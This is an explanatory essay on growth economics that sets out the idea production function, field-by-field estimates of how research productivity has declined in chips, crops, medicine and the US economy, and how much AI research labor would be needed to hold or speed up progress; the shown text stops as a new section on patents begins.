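# How much AI research labor would offset declining research productivity across science

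## What does it mean that ideas are getting harder to find, and where does AI enter the equation?

From 1971 until the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern engineers call Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) showed that each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

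Economists say that "ideas are getting harder to find" when progress stays roughly steady only because more and more people work on it. They see this pattern in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole. The supply of people is limited, so some researchers now ask whether AI systems could provide the extra effort, and how much they would need to provide. Most attempts at an answer start from one equation, which relates the rate of progress to the number of researchers and the current level of technology.

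### Research effort and research productivity

The chip result rests on two measurements, one of progress and one of research effort. Progress is the growth of transistor density, a steady 35% a year. To measure research effort, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in an earlier working paper of the same title, add up the research spending of some 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divide it by the wage of a skilled worker. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it went on equipment and materials. Dividing by the wage corrects for the rise in salaries as a country gets richer, since a laboratory whose budget and salaries both double can hire no more people than before. It also adjusts for talent, since a less able recruit earns less and so adds less to the total.

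Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research effort. For chips, the rate of progress stayed at 35% a year while effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a drop of 6.8% a year. The estimated fall ranges from a factor of 8, using a narrow count of the industry's relevant research, to a factor of 26, using a broad one.

An "idea" in this literature is a percentage improvement, such as 1% more transistors per chip or 1% more corn per acre. Research productivity can therefore fall even if a field publishes as much as ever and its absolute gains haven't shrunk, because those gains may be a smaller percentage of what the field has already achieved. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

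The usual measure of technology for a whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital. It rises when people find better ways of using the workers and machines they have. The economist Robert Solow worked out how to calculate its growth in the 1950s. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of growth theory, recounts that US output per worker more than doubled between 1909 and 1949, while capital per worker rose by only about 30%, and that Solow attributed 87.5% of the gain in output per worker to technical factors.

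Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s. TFP growth has fallen slightly over the same period, so research productivity across the economy has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Effort actually grew by 4.3% a year, doubling only every 16 years, so TFP growth slowed.

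### The idea production function

The equation that economists use to describe all this is the idea production function:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as TFP, transistor density or crop yield, and the left-hand side is its percentage growth per year. S is research effort. The constant α is how much progress a unit of effort brings at the starting level of technology. It drops out of most calculations about AI because they compare one rate of progress with another.

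The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, describes how the rate of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is below 1, progress rises less than proportionally because some work is duplicated, as when two laboratories chase the same result or several firms race for one patent. At a λ of 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by 68%, and a hundredfold increase raises it about 32-fold.

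Nobody has established the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues mainly use 1, partly because their wage-based measure of effort already gives less weight to weaker recruits, and also test 0.75. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 0.75 for its calculations about AI. It also cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute around half of the apparent crowding to a decline in researchers' average ability as research expands. Copies of an AI system would not decline in ability this way, which is a reason to expect a λ closer to 1 for AI. But copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people with different training do, which could make λ lower instead.

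The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, describes how past progress affects future progress. With a β of 2.4, a research workforce of fixed size makes progress at less than a fifth of its former rate once technology has doubled. Theorists have offered several reasons for this. An invention is valuable only if it beats the best existing one, and that standard keeps rising. Researchers also have to learn more before they reach the frontier, and they specialize more narrowly, which makes it harder to connect distant fields.

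Past discoveries also help, since they supply tools and knowledge, and β measures the net effect. Some papers instead use φ, which equals 1 − β. As Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, φ refers to absolute improvements in A and β to percentage improvements. When β is between 0 and 1, absolute gains get easier over time while percentage gains get harder. When β is above 1, as in estimates for the whole economy, even absolute gains get harder. The values for individual fields vary a great deal.

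Duplication and difficulty both lower measured research productivity, but only duplication eases when there are fewer researchers. If half of all researchers left and λ were 0.75, each remaining researcher would be about 19% more productive because their work would overlap less. The difficulty that β measures would not fall, since the easy discoveries would still be gone. The two effects are hard to separate in historical data because research effort and technology rose together. The more of the decline an economist attributes to duplication, the less is left for difficulty to explain. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the chip study's economy-wide estimate of β is 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75.

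### Why steady progress needs ever more researchers

Suppose that technology grows at the same percentage rate every year. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, even though both S and A are changing. The term S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S. The term A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. They cancel out when

λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

and dividing by β gives the steady state:

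growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ as 0.75, β as 2.4 and the growth of research effort as 4% a year, which is close to its average since 1930. Multiplying 0.75 by 4% and dividing by 2.4 gives TFP growth of 1.25% a year. To sustain that rate, research effort has to keep growing by 4% a year, doubling about every 17 or 18 years. This is slower than the 13-year doubling above because the 13-year figure corresponds to a higher estimate of β and to TFP growth of about 1.5%.

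Over a century the requirement compounds. Research effort has to rise about fiftyfold, and technology improves by a factor of about 3.5.

In the steady state, how fast effort must grow to sustain a given rate of progress depends only on the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 gives almost the same answer as a λ of 0.75 with a β of 2.4, so the dispute over duplication makes little difference. It matters much more for a sudden increase, because multiplying the rate of progress by ten at once takes ten times the effort if λ is 1 and about 21.5 times if λ is 0.75.

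The equation also describes growth away from the steady state. With the values above, if research effort stopped growing, TFP growth would slow from 1.25% a year to half that after about 33 years and a quarter of it after a century. If instead the number of researchers doubled once, on top of the usual 4% growth, TFP growth would jump to about 2.1% a year and then fall back towards 1.25%, losing half of the extra growth in about fifteen years. In the long run, the level of technology would be about 24% higher than without the doubling, but it would again be growing at 1.25% a year.

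Growth theory did not always have this feature. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, which later earned him a Nobel Prize, the growth of A is α × S. This is the same function with λ at 1 and β at 0. A constant number of researchers is then enough for constant growth forever, and permanently doubling that number would permanently double the growth rate. Romer reasoned that an engineer today achieves more than an equally skilled engineer did a hundred years ago because today's engineer can use everything that people worked out in between. *Draft for comment* reproduces passages in which Romer admitted that the model largely assumes steady growth rather than deriving it, and left it to later evidence whether research opportunities were running out.

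Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the chip study, presented such evidence in 1995. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987. In Romer's model, growth should have risen about fivefold, but no such increase had occurred. Jones generalized the equation so that existing technology could slow further progress. Economists call the resulting models semi-endogenous because research drives growth inside the model, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can increase, which is determined outside it. Later theorists have kept this conclusion. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026), putting more money and people into research raises the level of technology and can speed up growth for a time, but the long-run rate depends on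 population growth.

The difficulty for future growth is population. The share of people who do research can rise for a long time, but it cannot pass 100%. Better education makes each researcher more productive, though Jones argues that the gain is a fixed amount, not a percentage that compounds every year. By his accounting, population growth explains only around 20% of American growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better allocation of people and resources, and a growing share of effort going into research. None of these can continue indefinitely, so maintaining the present growth rate with human researchers alone may become harder even if nothing else changes.

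### AI as an addition to research effort

AI enters the equation through S. Instead of counting only people, research effort becomes a sum:

S = human researchers + human-equivalent AI researchers

A human-equivalent AI researcher is the amount of AI work that contributes as much to research as one human does. The unit measures output, so it need not correspond to one running copy of a model. Matching one good scientist might take a hundred copies in one field, while a single copy might do the work of a hundred scientists in another. Parity is the point at which AI contributes as much research labor in total as humans do.

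The growth rate of S is then the average of the human and AI growth rates, weighted by their shares of the total, so AI labor can grow very fast for years with little visible effect. Suppose human effort grows by 4% a year and AI effort by 100%. When AI makes up 1% of the total, research effort as a whole grows by about 5% a year. When AI makes up half, it grows by 52%. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this arithmetic to argue for a sudden speed-up. They argue that global research effort now grows by less than 5% a year and AI labor grows many times faster, so AI's growth rate will largely determine the overall rate once AI is a large share of the total.

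If the AI workforce matched the human research workforce and then grew only as fast, it would double S once. As described above, progress would speed up at first, but the effect would fade, leaving technology about 24% higher in the long run. For a lasting change in the rate of progress, the AI workforce has to keep growing faster than human research did.

Writing S as a sum relies on the strong assumption that AI work fully substitutes for human work. If it does, a given amount of effort counts the same whether it comes from people, machines or a mixture, and research could continue with no people at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse state this assumption but qualify it, because research also needs physical experiments, equipment and waiting time, any of which may become a bottleneck.

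Jones writes of AI that could "augment or even replace people as researchers", but the calculation applies only to replacement. If AI instead mainly makes human researchers more productive, it acts more like a multiplier on their number. A tool that made every scientist twice as productive would double S once. To match the effect of a growing research workforce, the tool would have to keep improving every year.

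### Holding, restoring or accelerating progress

How much AI labor is "enough" depends on the goal, and writers on the subject have quite different goals.

The most modest aim is to hold today's rate of progress. With the values above, this requires total research effort to keep growing by 4% a year, with AI supplying only the part of this growth that people do not. AI would have to supply none of it if human research effort kept growing by 4% a year, and all of it if human effort leveled off.

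A more ambitious aim is to restore an earlier, higher rate, such as that of the American productivity surge of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) cover in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*. Research effort would have to jump to a higher level to lift the rate, and then grow faster than before, because quicker progress also uses up the easier discoveries more quickly. The surge is an awkward model for an AI program, though. According to Bloom and colleagues, TFP growth rose by more than research effort did in the 1990s, so research productivity was slightly higher than in the 1980s. The equation can give the number of researchers that would have an equal effect today, but a rise in their number doesn't fully explain the original surge.

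MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a large acceleration, in which a decade brings as much technological progress as a century of 1.25% annual TFP growth. They calculate that research effort would have to grow by around 100% a year, rising by a factor of 600 or more over the decade. At the ordinary pace, the same progress takes a fiftyfold rise over a century. The faster pace accounts for the difference. At any given level of technology, progressing ten times as fast takes ten times as much effort if no work is duplicated, and about 21.5 times as much with duplication when λ is 0.75.

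## How steep are diminishing returns in different fields?

Estimates of the difficulty parameter β run from about 0.2 for computer chips to about 3 for the American economy and 7 for corn. Any calculation of the AI labor a field needs depends on β. Most of the estimates come from Bloom and colleagues, who applied the same method to chips, farming, medicine and several hundred listed companies. Because the estimates use different units of progress, they don't show that corn is 35 times as hard to improve as chips.

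In the late 1990s, several economists argued that research productivity might be constant within every product line, even though it was falling in the national statistics. A growing economy makes more kinds of products, and if a larger research workforce spreads out over all of them, the number of researchers per product need not rise. On this view, a fixed team of corn breeders could keep corn yields growing at the same percentage rate forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this with field-level data and found that research productivity was falling in nearly every field.

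Research productivity has fallen for the whole economy as well as for individual technologies. The economy-wide measure uses TFP growth, which includes the contribution of new kinds of products, so new technologies, from steam power to gene editing, don't seem to have fully offset any limits reached by older ones.

### From research spending to β

Corn is a typical case. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) measure progress as growth in bushels harvested per acre planted on American farms. Bad weather and pests cut yields far more than good years raise them, so they smooth out the yearly swings and use average growth over five years. To measure research effort, they add up public and private spending on corn research and divide it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. One version of the series covers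 only research into better seeds, and a second adds research into crop protection.

Research spending is hard to match to output, which limited the fields that Bloom and colleagues could study. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes their explanation for leaving out the price of light, which has fallen for a very long time. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and Bloom and colleagues did not know how to build a research series that covered everything relevant.

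With both series in hand, β follows from the idea production function. If λ is 1, dividing both sides by S gives

research productivity = α × A^(−β)

so a 1% rise in the level of technology lowers research productivity by about β percent. Rearranged, this becomes

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of A

For chips, research productivity falls by about 7% a year while transistor density grows by 35%, which gives a β of 0.2 (7 divided by 35). For the American economy, research productivity falls by about 5% a year while TFP grows by 1.5%, which gives a β of more than 3.

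Research productivity in chips falls by about 13% each time transistor density doubles, while research productivity across the economy falls by about 90% each time TFP doubles. But density doubles every two years, whereas TFP growing at 1.5% a year takes about 46 years to double.

### Estimates by field

Most of the estimates below come from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. A dash means that progress is not measured as a growth rate, so β has no comparable value.

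| Field and measure of progress | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Half-life in years | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Chips, transistor density | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Farm sector, TFP, American research | 1970–2007 | about 3.7% | 19 | 2.2 |
| Farm sector, TFP, worldwide research | 1980–2010 | about 5.5% | 13 | 3.3 |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
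| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Cotton yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | rises 1.3% | doubles in 55 | −0.9 |
| New drugs, number approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 | – |
| Cancer, years of life saved per publication | 1975–2006 | 0.6% | 116 | – |
| Cancer, years of life saved per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 5.1% | 14 | – |
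| Heart disease, years of life saved per publication | 1968–2011 | 3.7% | 19 | – |
| Heart disease, years of life saved per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 7.2% | 10 | – |
| Listed firms, sales | three decades since 1980 | 11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

In the published paper, β for the whole economy is slightly lower, at about 3.1. The farm sector values are derived from the online appendix, where Bloom and colleagues redo all their calculations assuming that skilled wages rose one percentage point a year faster than the college series. With faster wage growth, the same budgets would have hired fewer researchers, so the measured decline in research productivity is one percentage point a year smaller. The table adds that point back to make the farm sector comparable with the rest.

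As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and graduates' average pay would then understate how much pay has risen for an equally able person. The faster-growing wage series is meant to correct for this. With it, β falls to 2.5 for the economy and from 7.2 to 6.4 for corn, but stays at 0.2 for chips. Dividing by GDP per person instead of a wage gives nearly the same results.

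Allowing for duplication has a larger effect. With λ at 0.75, research productivity falls by 4.1% a year across the economy instead of 5.3%, and by 5.1% a year in chips instead of 6.8%. For new drugs, the half-life of research productivity lengthens from 20 years to 34.

#### Crops

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, and most estimates of β for these crops lie between 2.5 and 7. The estimates depend as much on which research is counted as on the crop. Including crop protection research lowers β from 7.2 to 4.5 for corn, from 6.3 to 3.8 for soybeans and from 6.8 to 3.7 for wheat, because measured research effort then grows more slowly.

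For cotton, the wider series reverses the result. Research productivity rises by 1.3% a year and β is negative, which would mean that each improvement in yield made the next one easier, so a fixed number of researchers would make faster and faster progress. This is weak evidence for optimism about cotton, since the narrower series covers the same crop over the same forty years and gives a β of 2.5. The disagreement shows that data for a single crop can be too limited to determine even whether β is positive or negative.

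Counting only seed research, corn and wheat have almost the same β, even though research productivity fell much faster for corn (9.9% a year) than for wheat (6.1%). Corn yields also grew faster, at about 1.4% a year against 0.9%, so each percent of yield growth came with a similar decline in research productivity for both crops.

For the farm sector as a whole, β is 2.2, or 3.3 when counting research worldwide, which also benefits American farmers. Both values are lower than those for most single crops. Farm TFP also reflects livestock, machinery and better management, so it draws on a wider range of research. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, object to the whole approach because it divides each year's growth by that year's researchers, although farm research affects productivity over many later years.

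#### Medicine

For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count new molecular entities, which are approved medicines that are not versions of an existing one. The yearly number of American approvals has shown very little trend, while research effort rose ninefold after 1970. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but approvals then picked up, and by 2014 the overall decline was a factor of 5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the end date. Productivity fell by an average of about 6.5% a year up to 2007, and by 3.5% a year over the whole period.

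Here, each approved drug counts as one idea, whereas in the other fields an idea is a percentage improvement. This is a lenient standard, because an industry that won approval for 25 drugs every year with the same number of researchers would show no decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a simple count also gives a major cancer drug the same weight as a marginal one.

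They therefore also look at particular diseases. They measure progress by the years of life saved by falling death rates, and research effort by the number of scientific publications about the disease, or only those that involve clinical trials. The calculation doesn't use spending or wages.

The estimated decline in cancer research productivity depends on which publications are counted. Between 1975 and 2006, the number of cancer publications grew by a factor of 3.5, and the years of life saved per publication fell by only 0.6% a year. With λ at 0.75, productivity rose by 0.4% a year. But the number of publications involving clinical trials grew by a factor of 14, and research productivity measured against them fell by 5.1% a year.

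Neither the number of publications nor the number of trials is a good proxy for the number of cancer researchers. Many publications have little to do with treatment, and scientists may publish more or less per person than they used to. Trials are closer to treatment, but their share of all cancer publications quadrupled over the period. Part of their growth therefore came from a shift toward trials rather than from more research, so the 5.1% figure probably overstates the decline. The choice of measure matters less for breast cancer and heart disease, because research productivity falls substantially by either measure.

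Research productivity in cancer also began to fall late. It rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial publication in 1985 to just over one in 2006. A single β cannot describe both the rise and the fall. Bloom and colleagues suggest that some areas of research may generally go through both phases.

#### Listed firms

Chips, crops and diseases might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also use the accounts of publicly traded American companies. They measure research productivity by dividing a firm's growth over a decade by its effective number of researchers, then compare it across decades. Among the 469 firms tracked over three decades, research productivity fell by 11.1% a year when growth was measured by sales. It rose at only 12% of these firms and stayed roughly constant at about 4% of them.

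Estimates of β for companies range from 0.9 to 1.8, depending on whether growth means sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. These values are less reliable than those for chips or corn. A company's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to its research, and young companies tend to slow down as they get larger. The baseline sample also leaves out every decade in which a firm shrank. When Bloom and colleagues include those decades and treat growth below 1% as 1%, the sample doubles to 986 firms and research productivity still falls 10.3% a year. The company data are useful mainly as evidence that the decline is widespread.

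### Why chips have the lowest β

Research productivity falls faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β. If progress is steady, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as research effort rises, so the 6.8% yearly fall in chips reflects how quickly the industry added researchers. β is low in chips because it compares that fall with the progress the extra researchers brought, which was large. Each 1% growth in research effort went with about 5% growth in transistor density, compared with about 0.3% growth in TFP for the economy.

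Bloom and colleagues think chip companies kept hiring more researchers because computing is useful almost everywhere. Demand for better chips grew so fast that it was worth paying for more research even as each researcher achieved less. In a field with less demand, research effort would have grown more slowly, and research productivity would have fallen more slowly too. They mention airplane speed, and perhaps education, as possible examples of the opposite case, where β may be large and progress slow.

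AI research labor may still be worthwhile in a field where research productivity has fallen steeply. The fall may reflect how many people companies have already put into the field because the returns were good.

Even with a low β, chip progress would slow if research effort stopped growing. Under the equation, the growth rate of transistor density would halve in about 14 years with a fixed number of researchers. TFP growth would take about 20 years to halve, using the round figures of 5% and 1.5%. (The 33 years given earlier assumes slower growth and a lower β.) Chips slow down sooner because, at 35% a year, the industry uses up the easier improvements very quickly. The halving time depends on the product of β and the rate of progress, and this product is 7% for chips and 5% for the economy.

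### How β depends on the unit of progress

A change of unit can change β without any change in the research itself. Suppose that an economist measures technology as B = A^k instead of A. B then grows k times as fast as A, and the idea production function becomes

growth of B = k × α × S^λ × B^(−β/k)

The equation has the same form as before, but the difficulty parameter is now β/k. Research productivity still falls by the same percentage each year, because multiplying the rate of progress by a constant does not affect how fast it declines relative to effort.

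For example, engineers could measure the same advances in chips by the number of transistors that fit along a millimeter instead of in a square millimeter. That number is the square root of density, so k is one half. Measured progress would be 17.5% a year instead of 35%, and β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2.

In their online appendix, Bloom and colleagues estimate β for the semiconductor industry from total factor productivity (TFP) as well as from transistor density. TFP grows by roughly 15% a year, much more slowly than density. With the faster wage series, β is 0.3 by TFP and 0.2 by density, even though research productivity falls more slowly by the TFP measure.

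The economy-wide value of β also depends on how technology is measured. When technology improves, firms invest in more capital, so in the long run output per worker rises by more than TFP. If capital earns a third of national income, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by about 1.5%. Measuring technology by its long-run effect on output per worker would therefore set k at 1.5 and reduce a β of 3.1 to about 2.1.

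Whether β exceeds 1, the threshold above which absolute gains get harder to achieve, also depends on the unit. A β of 0.8 for transistors per square millimeter would be 1.6 for transistors per millimeter. For the same chips, absolute gains would be getting easier when measured per square millimeter and harder when measured per millimeter.

Some fields have no natural unit of progress. Erdil and colleagues study Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose strength is usually measured in Elo, a points scale for chess players. They convert Elo points into software efficiency, the factor by which a new version cuts the computing needed for the same strength of play, and find that 100 points are worth about a doubling. A program that climbs from 3,000 to 3,050 points in a year improves by 1.7% in Elo and by about 42% in efficiency, so a β based on Elo would be many times higher than one based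 on efficiency.

For such cases, Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a unit in which exponential growth of research effort should eventually produce exponential growth of A. This rules out some bad choices, such as treating a rating scale as a level of technology. It does not settle whether to use transistors per millimeter or per square millimeter, because if one grows exponentially, so does the other.

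The same caution applies to the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find". An OECD review of the debate found considerable agreement about the decline, but only for progress "measured in a particular way".

Ranking fields by β is misleading unless their units are comparable, and transistors per chip and bushels per acre are not. A sounder comparison is how fast each field's research effort must grow to sustain its past rate of progress. When λ is 1, this required growth equals β times the past rate of progress, and it is the same whatever units are used. It is about 7% a year for chips, 5% for the economy, 6% to 10% for corn and 3% to 6% for wheat, which makes chips one of the more demanding fields.

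The comparison still depends on the target, because the past growth rate is about 1.4% a year for corn and 35% for chips. Calculating the need for AI researchers from a published β requires a target in the same unit used to estimate that β. Combining a goal of doubling "progress in chips" with a β for TFP, for example, would give a meaningless number.

### How precise is the estimate for the economy?

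Dividing one growth rate by another gives a value for β but no margin of error. Erdil and colleagues estimate that margin for American TFP, using the same data on TFP and research effort from 1948 to 2014. They add random shocks to the idea production function and find the parameter values that make the observed data most likely. They repeat the fit 100 times with a resampling technique to measure how much the estimates vary.

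Their main quantity is λ/β, the long-run growth in technology from each 1% of growth in research effort. The published β of 3.1, with λ at 1, corresponds to 0.32. Dividing average TFP growth of 1.41% a year by effort growth of 5.15% gives 0.27, and the statistical fit gives about 0.25 (standard error 0.056). At 0.25, research effort has to grow by 4% a year for every 1% of TFP growth, compared with 3.1% on the published estimate. Moving the fit by one standard error in either direction puts the required effort growth between 3.3% and 5.1%.

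This fairly narrow range depends on the assumption that more research effort leads to more progress. In 6 of the 100 repetitions λ came out negative, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Erdil and colleagues excluded those cases as unrealistic. If they are included, the margin of error has no limit. The data alone do not rule out a λ of zero, so the range is informative only to someone who already accepts the assumption on other grounds.

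The separate values of λ and β are far less certain than their ratio. The best fit has β at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8. These estimates are consistent with the values used by Bloom and colleagues (β = 3.1, λ = 1) and by MacAskill and Moorhouse (β = 2.4, λ = 0.75). TFP and research effort rose so closely in step, with a correlation of 0.974, that 66 years of data provide only about as much information for separating the two parameters as three independent observations would.

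Pooling many studies is another way to separate the two parameters. Erdil and colleagues cite two such reviews by Neves and Sequeira, from 2018 and 2020, which found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas and fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at the same time. Bloom and colleagues' baseline instead assumes no duplication and attributes all of the decline to difficulty. If the reviews are closer to the truth, a sudden influx of AI researchers would at first speed up progress by less than the baseline implies, but the field would also get harder more slowly as it advanced.

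## How far can these estimates be trusted?

If β for the American economy is 3.1 and λ is 1, research effort has to grow by about 4.7% a year to keep TFP growing at 1.5%. If β is only 1, effort has to grow by just 1.5% a year, which would leave a much smaller gap for AI to fill. Economists have raised several objections to the 3.1 figure, some of which would lower the estimate of AI labor needed and some of which would raise it.

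### Duplication or difficulty

The estimate of 3.1 assumes a λ of 1, meaning no duplication. Bloom and colleagues say in slides presenting their paper that a different λ changes only the size of the trend, so readers can easily substitute their own value.

To see what the substitution does, write the idea production function in yearly percentage changes:

change in the rate of progress = λ × growth of S − β × growth of A

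American research effort grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by about 1.5%. If λ is 1, all of the growth in effort should have sped up progress, and β has to be large enough to explain why it didn't. If λ is 0.75, a quarter of that growth (1.1 percentage points) went into duplicated work, so rising difficulty accounts for less of the missing progress. Dividing 1.1 by the 1.5% growth in TFP shows that β falls by about 0.7, from 3.1 to 2.4.

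Holding TFP growth steady takes nearly the same effort with either pair of values, but a sudden speed-up takes more effort with the lower λ.

Better statistics are unlikely to settle the matter, because effort and TFP rose almost in step. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than an equation with λ at zero, in which effort has no effect. They find that often no available measure does. The data may be too sparse, or the measure may leave out something important, such as discoveries in neighboring fields, so this result doesn't mean that research is useless. If such discoveries are what is missing, AI labor added to one field alone would achieve less than the equation predicts.

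A measure of effort can also be too narrow. For computer chess, an economist could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Using it gives a higher β and therefore a higher estimate of how fast effort must grow. That estimate is too high if the wider group was responsible for the progress.

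### The falling ability of researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, dispute Bloom and colleagues' claim that their measure of effort already adjusts for talent. The measure divides research spending by an average wage. Less able recruits add less to spending, but they also lower that average wage.

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each, then hires 100 more who are half as productive and earn $50,000 each. Its spending and its effective research effort both rise by half. But the average wage falls to $75,000, so dividing the new spending of $15 million by the average wage gives 200 researchers, and effort appears to have doubled. An economist who therefore expected progress to double would wrongly conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

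To estimate how much this matters, Ekerdt and Wu combine census data with a survey that asks college graduates whether research is their main activity. Between 1960 and 2017, researchers grew from 0.6% to 1.4% of the American labor force, mainly because far more people went to college. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. Earnings among graduates became more unequal as colleges expanded, which is consistent with less able people joining more able ones. Researchers who left for other work had also earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than average.

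They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% over the period, or about 1.2% a year. The number of researchers in their data grew by 2.6% a year, so effective effort grew by only 1.4% a year. With λ at 1 and TFP growth at 1.5%, this adjustment lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93. The unadjusted 1.72 is well below 3.1 because their count of researchers grows more slowly than the spending-based measure used for the 3.1 estimate. Subtracting the same 1.2 points from the growth of the spending-based measure would lower the 3.1 estimate to about 2.3, close to the 2.5 that Bloom and colleagues obtained when they assumed faster growth in skilled wages.

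Correcting for researchers' ability lowers the estimate of how fast AI labor would need to grow. By Ekerdt and Wu's figures, keeping total factor productivity growth at 1.5% requires research effort, measured in researchers of constant ability, to grow by 1.4% a year, about half the rate that a simple headcount implies. Extra copies of an AI model are as able as the first, so AI labor would only need to grow at the lower rate. A human workforce that kept drawing in weaker recruits would need to grow faster.

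MacAskill and Moorhouse count this fall in ability as part of the apparent crowding among researchers, but Ekerdt and Wu treat falling ability and duplication as separate effects. Average ability depends on the share of the workforce that does research, while duplication depends on the number of researchers. If a country's population and its research workforce both doubled, average ability would stay the same, but twice as many people would be pursuing the same results. The finding is therefore a reason to lower β, but it is little evidence about whether λ would be closer to 1 for AI.

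The 49% figure depends on a strong assumption, which Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge. They attribute the entire rise in pay inequality among graduates to the changing mix of people. If employers also began to pay more for the same talent, ability fell by less.

Other evidence supports at least the direction of these estimates. In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare two generations of Americans who took the same aptitude test. Scientists and engineers in the younger generation scored lower than those in the older one, but other workers' scores did not fall in this way. They also find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Part of that gap may arise because the newer inventors had less experience.

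### TFP as a measure of ideas

Even a perfect count of researchers would give the wrong β if TFP were a poor measure of what they produce. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they estimate how much of output comes from labor and capital and treat the remainder as TFP. Erdil and colleagues describe how this remainder changes with the model. For example, crediting more growth to education leaves less for TFP. Leaving out an input such as land can bias the result, as can companies with a lot of market power.

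TFP also rises when workers and capital move to more productive uses, even without new inventions. If 0.3 points of the 1.5% yearly growth came from such moves, research produced only 1.2%, and β rises from 3.1 to 3.9. Research effort would still have to grow about 4.7% a year to keep ideas growing at 1.2%. But if the gains from better allocation ran out, the full 1.5% would have to come from ideas, which would require effort to grow 5.8% a year.

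The estimates could also be too high. If tighter regulation held back output while technology kept improving, TFP growth would understate the growth of ideas. That would inflate β and, in turn, the estimate of the AI labor needed for a given rate of technological progress.

Research productivity has also declined in chips, crops and medicine, where Bloom and colleagues measure progress directly, so the decline is not just an artifact of using TFP. But they use different units for different fields, so those results can't replace the economy-wide β.

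### Past progress or the passage of time

In *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott (2023) used data on American firms to test whether past discoveries make new ones harder to find. They found that firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock of knowledge is larger, and that the highest research productivity achieved by any firm has risen over time. Research productivity still declined from year to year after they accounted for knowledge and research labor. They conclude that depletion of ideas does not seem to explain the decline.

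Their result allows β to be above zero. If a larger stock of knowledge raises the output of new knowledge less than proportionally, β lies between 0 and 1. The result fits poorly with a β of 3, at which doubling the stock would cut the output of new knowledge by three quarters for a fixed research effort. The comparison is rough, though, because a firm's knowledge and a country's TFP are measured in different units.

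If depletion isn't the cause, research productivity may be falling for reasons that depend on time rather than on progress. Total factor productivity grew fairly steadily, so both explanations fit the past about equally well. Both also imply that research effort must keep growing by about 4.7% a year to hold the present rate of progress.

The two explanations imply different amounts of research effort if AI is meant to speed up progress. Suppose the goal is to double TFP growth to 3% a year. With λ at 1, research effort has to double immediately under either explanation. Effort must then grow by 9.3% a year if past progress makes ideas harder to find, but 4.7% a year is still enough if research productivity simply falls with time. After 30 years, total effort would have to be about 29 times its starting level in the first case and about 8 times in the second.

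### Patents and growth at American firms

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue that the standard method doesn't separate how well research produces ideas from how well ideas produce growth. When growth is disappointing, economists can always make the equation fit by choosing a higher β, even if researchers are finding as many ideas as ever and something else is holding growth back.

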